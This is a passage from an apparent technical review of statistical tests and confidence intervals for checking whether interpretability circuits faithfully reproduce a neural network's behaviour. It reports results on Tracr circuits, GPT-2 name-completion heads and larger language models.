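- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
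- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path. Since no one knows which edges are irrelevant, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those for comparison.

The tests covered two circuits built with Tracr and four published circuits from trained transformers. Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for completing names and ranges of years failed all three. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

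If a circuit meets the equivalence or independence criterion, the test will wrongly reject it at most, say, 5% of the time, so a failure is informative. A pass is less informative, because there may be too few data to reveal the circuit's faults. With enough data, almost any approximation would fail. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. Shi and colleagues offer a less strict test, which checks whether the circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. Several different circuits could pass any of these tests, so a p-value isn't the probability that a circuit is right. Calculating that probability would require priors and the probability of the data under rival circuits.

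### Intervals that allow early stopping

Asiaee's simplest interval for a circuit's average score, like any ordinary 95% interval, is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop testing when the results seem good enough, which makes errors more common. Asiaee therefore also provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

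In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler is assigned to each possible average m. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every result at odds that would be fair if m were the true average. If m is the true average, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the method drops m from the interval once the money reaches that amount.

Asiaee tested this on simplified versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, each keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' activations between two images and checked whether the simplified and full networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network had an estimated fidelity of 0.990, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 0.90. A simpler type of interval needed 1,141 tests. A certificate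 applies only to the kind of intervention used. When the chance of a swap was 50%, the same network's fidelity was only 0.689, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 0.90.

As a counterpart to a calibration test, Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true average, using 500 runs for each set-up. Coverage was 100% for the simpler intervals and 93% to 100% for the betting ones. Asiaee describes this as meeting the stated level, although 93% would be slightly low for a 95% interval. Asiaee says explicitly that the method solves the problem of estimating the score but does not identify the right causal structure.

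He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, extend such guarantees from a single circuit to claims such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer on over 90% of prompts". They accept a claim when

(probability of the data, averaged over all mechanisms) / (highest probability of the data under any mechanism that makes the claim false) ≥ 1/α

This resembles a Bayes factor, but the denominator uses the best-fitting false mechanism instead of an average over false ones. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most α, regardless of the true mechanism and the weights in the numerator.

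They checked this in cases where they could compute the exact answer. For GPT-2 small and five retrained models of the same design, they measured the effect of swapping every subset of 14 important heads on 2,048 pairs of name-completion prompts. When they simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. With a version of their rule suited to claims that a set of heads is sufficient, they accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials.

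The number of tests needed depends on how close the claim is to being false. If the best set of heads succeeds on 92% of prompts and the threshold is 90%, the minimum is about 1,260 tests on average for α = 0.05. If it succeeds on 91%, the minimum is about 5,230. If a false mechanism would produce exactly the same test results as the true one, no number of tests can distinguish them.

He and colleagues then tested seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 claims. Before each test, they predicted how many interventions it would take and gave an 80% interval. The actual number fell inside the interval for 89% of the certified claims, so the predictions were slightly underconfident. This checks calibration on interpretability experiments, but only for predictions about the number of interventions, not about the mechanism.

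They also calculate that the expected share of false claims among the 220 is below 5.1%. This bound is closer to what a calibrated posterior offers, but several sets of heads can make the same claim true, so the certificate for "at most three heads suffice" doesn't give the probability that the model normally relies on a particular three.
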